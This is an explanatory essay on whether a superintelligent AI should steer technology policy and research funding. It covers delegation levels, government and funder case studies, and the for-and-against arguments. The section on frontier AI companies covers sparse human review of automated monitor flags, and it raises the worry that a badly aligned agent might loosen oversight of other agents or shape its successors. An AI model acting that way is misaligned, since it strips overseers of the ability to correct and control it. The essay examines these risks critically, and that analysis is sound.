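# Should superintelligent AI steer technology policy and innovation?

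## What it means to steer technology, and how much of it an AI could do

Societies never develop every technology their scientists and engineers could, because money, permission and skilled people are scarce. Some lines of work go ahead, others wait for decades, and some never start. Steering technology means influencing which technologies people develop, in what order and under what conditions. A ministry steers when it writes a research budget, and so does a company when it closes one laboratory to pay for another. If an AI came to judge research directions better than any person, someone would have to decide how much of the steering to give it. The arrangements range from an AI that supplies forecasts to a minister to one that spends the research budget on its own. People who disagree about whether AI should steer technology often have different arrangements in mind.

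### Speed and direction

Steering technology means changing the direction of innovation, which is different from speeding it up. In *Austria 2025*, Janger, Kügler and colleagues (2017) surveyed the literature on innovation policy and found that policymakers usually state their goals in very general terms, as either a higher rate of innovation or a change in its direction towards some social goal. A country can double its research spending without changing how it divides the money, or it can divide the same budget differently.

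Total spending on research and development (R&D) can grow steadily while governments change what they fund. The OECD (2026) reported that total R&D spending across its mostly wealthy member countries grew by 2.6% after inflation in 2024, the same rate as in 2023. Within government research budgets, meanwhile, funding for energy and the environment fell by 8.0% and defence funding rose by 1.2%, with much larger defence increases in the European Union (11.5%) and Japan (17.9%).

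The order in which technologies arrive also matters, even when the technologies themselves are the same. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that the danger from intercontinental missiles depends partly on whether an effective missile defence arrives before or after many countries deploy them. Deliberately changing the order, by speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, is called differential technological development.

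Technology's direction is partly unplanned. *The politics of directionality in innovation policy* (De Graaff, Wanzenböck and Frenken, 2025) distinguishes the direction that particular actors give from the direction that emerges from changes in the system as a whole, and treats the process as political. For example, software accounts for a quarter of the research money of the world's biggest corporate investors, although no ministry decided that it should.

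### The levers and who holds them

Company research budgets are the largest lever for steering technology. The world spent roughly $3.8 trillion on R&D in 2024, by the OECD's estimate, and businesses accounted for 73% of R&D spending in OECD countries, up from 67% in 2010. The 2,000 companies in the European Commission's *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard* (2025) invested €1,446 billion, over 90% of all business-funded R&D. Four sectors (software, computing hardware, health and cars) accounted for more than 80% of that investment. Five American firms, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, account for much of the growing concentration. Executives and boards set these budgets, and they answer to shareholders.

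Research grants and other public funding are smaller than business funding, but they come in earlier. Businesses pay for 75% of all American R&D, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), but the federal government is the largest funder of basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular product in view. It pays for 40% of basic research, and businesses pay for 34%. Federal agencies committed $194 billion to R&D in the 2024 fiscal year, about half of it for developing products and processes. Legislatures set the totals, then officials and panels of scientists pick the projects. University laboratories do less than a third of the federally funded work, $44 billion of $142 billion in 2023 (in 2017 dollars), according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from the federal government's science statistics office, NCSES.

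Governments also steer technology through what they buy. According to the OECD, public purchasing came to 12.7% of GDP across its member countries in 2023. Health was the largest item, at 29.7% of the total, and regional and local bodies did 62.5% of the spending. A health service that promises to buy a new vaccine creates a market before the vaccine exists. The OECD lists encouraging innovative solutions among the aims that governments can pursue through purchasing, but the officials who would have to pursue it work in thousands of separate offices.

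Regulators can keep a finished product off the market or set the tests it must pass. Tax law influences companies more gently. In Prospect's *AI’s biggest secret* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu proposed taxing digital advertising revenue to make it less attractive for technology companies to build AI around collecting data and selling advertisements.

Patents give an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention. Legislatures write the terms and patent offices apply them, but companies receive most of the patents. The American patent office granted 326,000 patents for inventions in 2024. The National Science Board counts 47% of them as going to American applicants, and businesses received 85% of those. Committees set technical standards, the specifications that let one maker's charger fit another's phone, and company engineers do much of the drafting. Once a standard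 wins, less money tends to go to its rivals.

Computing power is the newest lever on the list. Research on AI, and increasingly research that uses AI, needs very large numbers of specialised chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to the group's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was probably the largest user among the leading developers at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. It owns very little hardware and rents nearly all the computing power it uses. Companies that rent out computing power on this scale can affect research programmes they do not run.

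Nobody holds all of these levers. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), an essay on AI-driven science, describes the agenda of science as distributed and varied, inefficient by many measures, and able to produce surprises that no planned system could have anticipated. Each holder would therefore decide separately whether to delegate to an AI, and one AI could gain a great deal of influence only because many of them had consulted it.

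### The Collingridge dilemma

Anyone steering a technology has to decide when to intervene. David Collingridge described why this is difficult in his 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

The gases known as CFCs fit the pattern. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. Governments could have restricted them then at almost no cost, but had no reason to. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. By then the gases were in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans around the world, and governments did not agree on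 a treaty to cut them until 1987.

A very capable AI would help more with the first half of the dilemma than with the second. Better forecasts would reduce early ignorance about a technology's effects. They would do little about a technology that is already entrenched, though earlier warnings would give people a chance to act before they came to depend on a new one. Collingridge's remedy was to keep decisions decentralised, designs flexible and steps small, rather than to count on better forecasts. People could then learn from mistakes while they were still easy to correct. That advice fits poorly with the idea of one far-sighted planner, human or AI.

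### Superintelligence, and where AI stands

Superintelligence here means an AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task, including research and strategy. Definitions in the literature are similar. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes general AI "greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans" and able to bring about revolutionary technological advances. Nielsen adds that "better" must have a reasonably clear meaning for the task, and that humans must not already be close to the best possible performance. The second condition excludes noughts and crosses. Poetry is borderline under the first, because readers disagree about what makes one poem better than another.

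The condition about clear meaning matters a good deal for technology policy. A superintelligence should predict better than any person whether a new battery will fall below a certain price within ten years, and its prediction can be checked. But there is no agreed way to score judgments about whether cheaper electricity is worth more than protection against the next pandemic, so it is unclear what it would mean to outperform humans at making them.

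Alignment is the degree to which an AI pursues what the people it acts for intend, and a highly skilled AI could still be badly aligned. Skill also wouldn't replace observation. Someone would still have to wait five years to learn whether a vaccine protects for five years. Nielsen takes this objection seriously, and expects a superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks and then run into new ones.

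As of December 2026, no publicly known system meets the definition, though parts of it are in place. AI systems already propose hypotheses, run analyses and write papers, and recent results suggest that they may eventually do this better and faster than human researchers, as Heidari and Mohseni note in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026). AI agents have also begun to choose research questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), people named only an area, in one or two sentences, and the agents picked the question and the results to report. Their choices clustered around a small set of well-documented public data. The same model chose to study caches and document retrieval when the area was computer science, and societal problems after the researchers changed one sentence of the instructions. All five evaluation runs used a single setting, so this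 is weak evidence about what AI would choose in general, but it does show that one easily overlooked sentence of instructions can greatly change what an AI studies.

### Four levels of delegation

People can hand over a decision to different degrees, and four of them are worth keeping apart.

At the lowest level the AI informs. A weather app gives a 70% chance of rain, and the family decides whether to have the picnic. Next, the AI recommends: a navigation system proposes a route, and nothing happens until the driver turns the wheel. At the third level the AI decides unless people overrule it. A spam filter works this way, since it moves a message out of sight and the message stays there unless the owner goes looking. At the highest level the AI decides alone, as an airbag controller does when it fires before anyone in the car could react. (The controller is a very simple program, but the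 division of authority is the same.)

The answer to "Should AI steer technology?" differs by level, sometimes even for the same people. Heidari and Mohseni insist on human direction, meaning that accountable people must judge which questions matter and what findings mean for human ends. They still welcome AI that informs and recommends by collecting the public's preferences and proposing research agendas. In return, they require that people set the standards for judging a proposal, adopt it for reasons they can state, keep real authority to reject it, and make any overrides openly. An AI that decides unless overruled might meet those conditions, depending on whether anyone really examines its decisions. Letting AI set research priorities alone would not meet them, though Heidari and Mohseni would delegate many routine choices.

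The AI's level of authority can also vary within one decision. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes that people set collective goals and acceptable risks while AI agents develop hypotheses, explore competing approaches and coordinate their own work. The AI would then have little authority over goals and a great deal over methods. The two will be hard to tell apart, because a choice of method can settle a question of value, such as how much evidence of safety is enough.

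### A fund with $100 million a year

A simple hypothetical case is a public fund whose board divides $100 million a year among three technologies. That is about one two-thousandth of what American federal agencies commit to R&D.

One candidate is a vaccine platform, a method that makers can reuse against a new disease by swapping in new genetic instructions. Its benefit is very large if an epidemic comes and much smaller if none does. Battery storage, which holds wind and solar power until people need it, has steadier and more measurable benefits. The last candidate is desktop DNA synthesis, which lets laboratories print DNA on their own machines. Many laboratories now order their DNA from specialist companies, which can check the order for dangerous sequences. Desktop machines would speed up much of biology, including vaccine research, but they could also let a malicious user avoid that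 check. How much the fund should spend on desktop synthesis may depend on how far the vaccine platform has progressed.

| Level | What the AI does | What the board does |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Estimates costs, benefits and hazards for each technology | Works out the split itself |
| Recommends | Proposes a split, say $50 million, $30 million and $20 million, with reasons | Votes before any money moves |
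| Decides unless overruled | Sets a split that takes effect after 30 days | Can block or change it within the 30 days |
| Decides alone | Sets the split and pays out | Has no say in the split |

The two middle rows differ in what happens if the board does nothing. No money moves if the AI has only made a recommendation, but the AI's choice takes effect if its decisions stand unless overruled. The two rows look alike, and a busy board might hardly notice moving from one to the other.

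### The two positions

Supporters of letting an AI choose research directions argue that the best judge should make the choice, whether or not that judge is human. Bostrom and colleagues write that such an AI might bring rapid progress in research, great improvements in health and lifespan, and a much larger economy. They also warn that it could discover cheap means of mass destruction, which supporters think makes good judgement about the order of discoveries even more valuable. A better-chosen research programme could save lives by curing a disease years sooner. Scientists and funders already choose most questions with little input from the people affected, so an AI that understood what the public wants could serve it better than they do.

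Opponents argue that people should keep the choice even if the AI would choose better. Heidari and Mohseni compare it to an election. They argue that a machine that could predict the winner with certainty would still not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. Their argument is about legitimacy, a decision-maker's right to have its decisions accepted even by people who disagree with them. Acemoglu, in Prospect, goes further and calls the belief that machines are better decision-makers than humans anti-democratic, and says the people who control the machines would often be the ones who rule. *The Industrialization of Research* warns that questions left out by a dominant AI research system would become slower to pursue and harder to fund, even though nobody had banned them.

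## What governments, funders and companies have already handed over

No government, research funder or AI company is publicly known to let an AI decide alone which technologies to develop. Several have handed smaller decisions to AI, such as which grant applications look too weak for full review or which experiment a laboratory runs next. The levels in the table are judgements about how each arrangement works in practice, and some are debatable.

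| Case | What the AI does | Who has the last word | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House research plan | Helps with the research, but chooses no grants | Officials and scientists | None, for the choice of grants |
| Automated laboratories | Choose the next experiment | Staff, who set the aim and can stop the run | Decides unless overruled |
| United Arab Emirates cabinet | Advises, without a vote | Ministers | Recommends |
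| Albania's AI "minister" | Helps people use government services; meant to award public contracts | The prime minister | Announced as deciding, but not shown to do so |
| La Caixa foundation | Picks out applications unlikely to succeed | People who check its choices | Recommends |
| AI companies, daily research | Writes code and designs experiments | Staff, who look at very little of it | Decides unless overruled |
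| AI companies, overall direction and releases | Proposes experiments and analyses tests | Senior staff | Recommends |

### The White House plan

In July 2026 the White House proposed new ways of choosing which research the American federal government funds. Michael Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set out the plan in *Science*, a report to the president. His main complaint is about peer review, in which scientists judge their colleagues' applications. He argues that panels that need a consensus often fund the least divisive proposals rather than the most promising ones. He also argues that they let an agency attribute its decisions to "the scientific community", so that no individual has to answer for them.

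His remedies mostly move the choice from panels to individuals. A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer approve a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. A private Danish foundation has tried this, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, has begun a pilot. Under "regranting", an agency gives working scientists money to pass on to others whose work they rate highly. Programme officers, who manage grants, would get more freedom to shape whole fields. None of these changes gives an AI a say in who receives a grant. A budget memorandum issued with the report set a 90-day deadline, in October 2026, for agencies with R&D budgets of at least $3 billion a year to explain how they would act on it.

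Some evidence also suggests that people can choose research better than they do now. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, gives selected scientists roughly $10 million over seven years and tolerates early failure. These scientists produced high-impact publications at nearly twice the rate of similarly accomplished scientists with federal grants. Some of that gap may come from the institute's skill at picking people, because matching scientists on past achievements cannot capture everything its selectors noticed. Still, any test of whether an AI chooses research well should compare it with the best human arrangements, not only with a slow committee.

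A separate proposal from the White House budget office would let political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, choose which applications receive federal money. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, have criticised it. Kratsios defended the change before a congressional committee, saying that too few applicants now aim for groundbreaking ideas and that NSF awards would still go by merit. In the science magazine Eos, Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of the National Institutes of Health, objected to Kratsios's report on different grounds. He thinks the government is trying to turn research funding into "a venture capital model".

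The American argument is mostly about which people should choose projects, but it also applies to AI, because an AI's recommendation could shield officials from blame just as a panel's does. Officials could blame the model if a project it recommended failed, but if they departed from its ranking, they would have to defend the choice as their own.

### Paying for AI and letting AI choose

The day after the report appeared, the White House published *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), which covers commitments to AI in research from more than 15 federal agencies. The Genesis Mission began at the Department of Energy in November 2025. It connects government supercomputers, AI models, scientific instruments and data, and aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. According to Exchange Monitor's *White House announces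 $5 billion in federal investments to Genesis Mission*, the energy secretary announced 278 selected projects at the same time. It is too early to know what the projects will produce.

Governments can spend billions on AI for science and still decide for themselves what to fund. When an agency buys a chemist an AI system, the agency has chosen both the chemist and the project. It would hand over that choice only if an AI decided whether the chemist or a physicist should get the money. For the Genesis Mission, for example, the president ordered the Department of Energy to name at least 20 scientific and technological challenges of national importance, in areas such as nuclear fusion and semiconductors. The government reviews the list every year.

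Paying for AI can nevertheless change the direction of research. Kratsios writes that the problems best suited to today's AI have a huge number of possible answers, plenty of well-organised data and a clear measure of success. Predicting the shapes of proteins met all three conditions, but many questions about ecosystems or rare diseases don't, because there is too little data or nobody agrees on how to measure success. Kovac reports that the $5 billion will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. If the total falls, more money for problems that suit AI probably means less for others. The budget memorandum partly addresses this by telling agencies to avoid projects that use AI without a clear reason.

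In some laboratories, AI already chooses the next experiment. The Department of Energy's national laboratories have built prototypes, among them the A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes inorganic materials. In these laboratories, people name the target, software proposes a recipe, and robots make and measure a sample. The software then uses the measurement to choose the next recipe. Nobody approves each step, though staff can stop the run. The memorandum asks agencies to invest in more such laboratories, where AI would also generate the hypotheses. These laboratories give AI real authority, but it is narrow because the people who set the target have already decided what the laboratory is for.

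Kratsios expects the AI's share to grow. He proposes automated systems that check published research by rerunning its analyses, and adds that the same systems "could tomorrow judge which machine-generated hypotheses merit experimental resources". He also imagines a market run largely by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. For example, a funder might offer a million dollars for the first proven drug target for a rare disease. An agent that spotted a promising lead would offer a smaller reward for repeating the experiment that produced it. Other agents would bid for the job and hire an automated laboratory, and software would pay them once the results were verified.

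People would still decide which breakthroughs in this market deserve the large rewards, and would step in when results were unclear. But agents would make most of the individual spending decisions, and those decisions would determine which leads anyone pursued. Kratsios says no mature version of this market exists. He ends by describing human researchers "setting directions" for what may be trillions of agents, but doesn't explain how they would keep track of so many.

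### An international statement and two cabinets

Daws (2026), in *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research*, reported in October 2026 that 17 countries had endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, a plan for AI in research that covers access to data, computing power and research integrity. Agreement on those subjects could make AI much more useful to scientists in the countries that signed, but it is not an agreement to let AI set their priorities.

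In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National AI System" would join the cabinet as a non-voting advisory member from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies, so it could influence decisions about technology. Ministers remain free to ignore it. Because the cabinet meets in private, outsiders can't easily tell how often ministers take its advice or whether it has changed a decision.

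Albania promised to hand over far more in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet minister responsible for public purchasing. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on the government's website, helping people obtain official documents. Rama said that it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts, and that this would rid them of corruption. If that had happened in full, an AI alone would have made the decisions in public purchasing, one of the main ways governments steer technology.

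The presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a person still answers for what it does. By the end of 2025 the government had not publicly identified any contract that Diella had awarded by itself. That December, the director of the state agency that developed Diella was put under house arrest during an investigation into rigged tenders. The allegations concern people rather than the software, but they point to a weakness in Rama's promise. People still have to write a tender's requirements and maintain the system that judges the bids, and a corrupt official in either job could tilt the result.

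### How La Caixa sorts applications

The La Caixa foundation, a large Spanish charity that funds health research, has handed part of its application review to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to reduce the number of applications that experts have to read. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes the method, citing a 2024 account by Carbonell Cortés and colleagues.

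The models screen applications before peer review and flag those that are unlikely to succeed. People then quickly check the flagged applications in case any are good. If they agree that an application is unlikely to succeed, the foundation rejects it. The rest go to expert reviewers as usual.

The models therefore recommend rejections and have no power to award money. The human check is also in a sensible place, because it is the only protection for a strong application that the models wrongly flag for rejection. A weak application that the models let through takes up some of the experts' reading time, but they will probably reject it anyway. The quick check protects strong applications only if the checkers form their own view of each one. If they came to approve nearly every suggestion without much thought, the models would in effect be deciding unless overruled, although the written procedure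 would be the same.

It is hard to know how many good projects such a system rejects, because there is seldom a chance to see how a rejected project would have turned out. Models' rankings agree only loosely with those of experts, which is one reason to use models to find the weakest applications and let people choose the winners. But human reviewers are an unreliable standard, since they often disagree sharply about the same application.

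Other funders have been more cautious about AI, though some have given up part of the choice by drawing lots among the applications that pass a first review for quality. A lottery doesn't measure scientific merit, but it has no bias, whereas a model biased against a certain kind of proposal may mark it down every year. UK Research and Innovation, which oversees government funding of academic research in Britain, let Thelwall and colleagues run six language models on 2,267 applications from 2023. The researchers had to work in a secure computing environment cut off from the internet, and the models couldn't influence the reviewers' scores because these had already been given.

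### What AI companies have handed over

The companies that build the most advanced AI have gone much further, using it to steer the development of AI itself. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what these companies have disclosed about using their own agents for research. Most of the team works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Their evidence has gaps because each company chooses what to publish and how to measure it.

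Governments, funders and companies can hand over doing the work, reviewing it or making the decisions. Companies have handed over most of the work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and its AI, Claude, writes more than 90% of the code added to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

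Anthropic has also handed most review of its agents' activity to automated monitors. The monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. Since only one or two records in every thousand are flagged, people read at most about one record in a million. Staff can overrule an agent at any time, but only if they notice what it has done. For routine research, then, "decides unless overruled" overstates how much control people have.

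People have kept the most control over decisions. Pistillo and colleagues find that staff still set the high-level directions of research. Senior people and committees also make the important go or no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model. This matches the White House report's vision for science as a whole, in which people choose the aims and AI does most of the work that follows.

Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February 2026, but an agent can lead a piece of research from start to finish without having any say over whether the company releases a model. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the rise to mean that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and release, though their detailed account is rightly more careful. The figure does show how quickly people are withdrawing from decisions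 made during the research. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and setting the direction was the only meaningful task left for a person.

### What may go next

Pistillo and colleagues think companies may soon begin to hand over two kinds of decision to AI agents. The first is direction-setting, which means choosing research questions and the experiments to answer them. The second is authorisation, which means approving steps that would be damaging or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as starting an expensive training run, releasing a model or loosening the oversight of other agents. The researchers worry most about a badly aligned agent using these powers to shape its successors.

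Companies have a strong reason to continue, because a process can run only as fast as its slowest step. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for a person to respond. In a ten-hour session with eight hours of waiting, an infinitely fast AI would save only two hours, while removing the wait would save eight. Research as a whole would not speed up fivefold, since staff run many sessions at once and some experiments can't be sped up. As agents get faster, the human share of the delay grows, and so does the temptation to remove it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may also fear losing to a rival that doesn't.

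According to the paper, the leading companies expect AI agents to develop their own successors between 2027 and 2028 without people directing, doing, reviewing or approving the work. Those dates are better read as forecasts of what AI will be able to do than as settled plans to put it in charge. OpenAI has said that AI could improve itself while people remain involved. Whether people do will depend on the companies' rules and on what governments require. At present, governments learn about the handover mainly from what the companies choose to publish.

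## The case for letting a superintelligent AI choose

The case for letting an AI choose the direction of technology is much older and more ambitious than AI companies' main reason for handing decisions to their agents, which is to save time. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make. He thought human survival depended on building it early.

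Good attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He expected such machines to make useful political and economic suggestions, which would still leave the choice with people. He thought people would need these suggestions because the machines would cause new problems simply by existing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), arguing that a superintelligence would be better than people at working out which policies lead to which results, and which means best serve a given aim. People could therefore "delegate many investigations and decisions to the superintelligence". These could include some questions of value, because people unsure how to judge an outcome could ask the AI to estimate how they would have judged it after thinking for a very long time, with better memories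 and more intelligence. All this assumes the AI is motivated to help, and Bostrom warned that humanity's entire future could depend on the goal its designers gave it.

Supporters now rely on four arguments. An AI might foresee the effects of technologies better than people do, keep up with events that move too fast for human institutions, help rivals reach agreements, and improve on a poor human record. Someone can accept one and reject the rest, and they don't all justify the same level of delegation.

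### Better foresight

Anyone who steers technology has to predict what each option will cost, who will use it and what else it will make possible. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expect AI to outperform the best human forecasters. They also expect it to anticipate the effects of policies well enough to help governments avoid disastrous miscalculations.

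MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, in part, that developers can train an AI in ways that don't work for people. For example, developers could give it everything written up to 2015, have it predict 2016, correct its mistakes and then move on a year. A person has only one working life to learn from failed forecasts, but an AI could practise on decades of history. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that this exact method might be difficult.

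They also hope that an AI with a good record on questions people can check would earn trust on questions they can't. This is the least certain step in the argument, because success at predicting battery prices is only weak evidence of skill at predicting what people will do with cheap DNA synthesis over thirty years. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, expert forecasters still beat the best language models, so the argument is about AI that did not yet exist.

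If a superintelligent AI really did choose better than people, leaving the choice to people could do serious harm. In an invented example, a public fund has to choose between two vaccine projects. One would save 10,000 lives and the other 2,000, but nobody knows which is which. A board that picks the better project 60% of the time would save 6,800 lives on average, and an AI that picks it 80% of the time would save 8,400. Leaving the choice to the board would mean an average of 1,600 fewer lives saved each time. Anyone who wants people to keep the choice has to explain what would justify that loss.

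### Getting protection before danger

Foresight is most valuable when a technology could do irreversible harm. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where white balls are technologies that greatly benefit people and a black ball is one that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn a great many balls without yet finding a black one, but they cannot uninvent a technology once they have drawn it.

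Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments have little capacity to prevent crimes, there is little capacity for global governance, and people have widely varying motives, with a few wanting mass destruction. Such a technology, or "black ball", could be a set of home biology tools that lets anyone with basic training kill millions, or a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whichever country strikes first. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

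If a future technology might destroy the civilization that invents it, the order in which technologies are developed matters. Bostrom argued for changing that order on purpose in 2002, when he introduced the term "differential technological development". He doubted that governments could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but thought they could influence when it arrived.

The timing of a protective technology can matter a lot. Suppose a dangerous technology brings a 2% risk of catastrophe each year until a protective one arrives. If protection comes five years after the danger, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.98^5, or about 90.4%, so the total risk is 9.6%. If it comes one year after, the risk is 2%. Bringing the protection forward by four years therefore removes almost four-fifths of the risk, even with no delay to the dangerous technology.

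When AI is advancing quickly, developing a protection a few months sooner may be enough for it to arrive before the danger it counters, as Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). If a dangerous capability will arrive in 24 months and the matching protection in 27, speeding up the protection by four months puts it first. The paper's examples of protective tools include AI that detects the spread of new viruses and screening systems that stop malicious users from making them.

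They also describe how a funder could bring such a tool forward by collecting the data developers need for training, writing a good test of the tool's performance, paying for computing power or removing obstacles to adoption. A single funder can often do these things without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually takes wide agreement. The fund in the example could pay for reliable screening on desktop DNA machines before paying anyone to make the machines cheaper.

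All of this assumes that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that they can do so reliably. A missile shield looks purely defensive, but a country that has one can strike first with less fear of retaliation. An army could vaccinate its own side and then release the disease. Some people see deliberately altering the climate as protection against global warming, while Bostrom has warned against forms of it that individuals could carry out on their own. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI, or might let companies and governments influence what people think. Nielsen finds that some well-informed people often call a technology obviously defensive while others call the same one obviously offensive. This worries him because funders increasingly use these labels to decide what to support.

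Nielsen also objects on political grounds that differential technological development responds to the risks of technology with more technology, which shifts power towards the people who build it. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but many people consider it a tool of tyranny, and Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

One reply is that some technologies are clearly protective. Nielsen himself accepts fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft as examples. In harder cases, a funder can stop asking whether a technology is protective and estimate its effect on total risk. A missile shield might make an attack less likely to succeed but more likely to be launched, and the balance could vary by country and over time. A superintelligence should be better than people at estimating that balance, so Nielsen's doubts partly strengthen the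 argument from foresight. He has also come to think it plausible that superintelligence will be essential for developing protective technologies.

However, his practical advice is to re-evaluate each technology regularly and get independent judgements from varied sources, which fits several AI advisers better than one AI in charge. Better forecasts also wouldn't settle every disagreement. Two people could agree on what a surveillance system will do and still disagree about whether it protects them, because one fears terrorists and the other fears the police.

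### Whether superintelligence should come first

Bostrom applies the same reasoning to superintelligence itself. In the early 2000s he compared it with advanced nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule and might let people make terrible weapons. Superintelligence could help people avoid the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, so humanity would have to survive both if nanotechnology came first. He assumed that someone would eventually build superintelligence if it was possible, and concluded that people should do so "with great care, as soon as possible". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* adds risks from nature, such as asteroid impacts and pandemics, which a superintelligence could almost eliminate.

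To test the argument with invented numbers, suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives and another technology has a 5% chance.

| Order of arrival | Assumption | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | AI removes the other risk | 10% |
| AI first | AI removes half of the other risk | 12.25% |
| AI first | AI doubles the other risk | 19% |
| AI second | Waiting leaves AI's risk unchanged | 14.5% |
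| AI second | Waiting halves AI's risk | 9.75% |

When AI comes second, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving the other technology and then a 90% chance of surviving AI. The chance of surviving both is 85.5%, so the total risk is 14.5%. Bostrom's order, with AI first, has a lower total risk of 10%. But if people use the extra time before AI to halve its risk, the chance of surviving AI rises to 95% and the total risk falls to 9.75%, slightly below the risk of building AI first.

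The result therefore depends mainly on how much safer AI becomes while people wait. With these numbers, the two orders are equally risky if waiting cuts AI's risk from 10% to about 5.3%, and waiting is better if it cuts the risk further. The other technology's risk also matters. If it were 10% too, waiting could never reduce the total risk, because people would face that 10% even if AI later became perfectly safe. Bostrom's advice reflects this tradeoff, since great care takes time and acting "as soon as possible" leaves little of it.

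Waiting might help. Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, imagines people in the Middle Ages rapidly developing technology to the verge of general AI. He argues that they would have made worse decisions than people today because they had worse political institutions and less understanding. By the same reasoning, a later generation might handle AI better than this one. Tomasik also gives the counterargument that conditions are fairly good now and could get worse, for example through another cold war.

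KIT's *The Central Argument Map*, a diagram of the reasoning in Bostrom's book, includes a further argument against waiting, the claim that society will prepare seriously for superintelligence only once research on it is under way. In 2014 that was a reason to start early, but it is a weaker reason to hurry now because the research is well under way and people can use any extra time to work on the safety of existing systems.

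The other important assumption is that AI removes the second risk. Nielsen objects that this is "not obvious at all", because AI might help attackers more than defenders. If AI doubled the second risk, building it first would give a total of 19%, the worst result in the table. Even if a superintelligence could help, governments that built it first and then ignored its advice about nanotechnology would face both risks in full, and the total would be 14.5% again. So although Bostrom's argument is about when to build AI, it also gives a reason to let AI influence what people build afterwards.

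### When events outpace institutions

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. By their estimate, the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the intellectual work AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. This hardly affects the overall rate while AI does only a little of the world's research, but once AI contributes about as much as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has. They expect some fields to accelerate more than others. Mathematics and computer science could speed up enormously, while drug development would still have to wait for trials.

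To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and far riskier course.

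People and their institutions would not speed up tenfold as technology would. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the American drug regulator, which must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. A key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. If technology advanced ten times faster, a month's delay would span ten months' worth of developments at today's pace. A fund whose board met every three months would face two and a half years' worth at each meeting.

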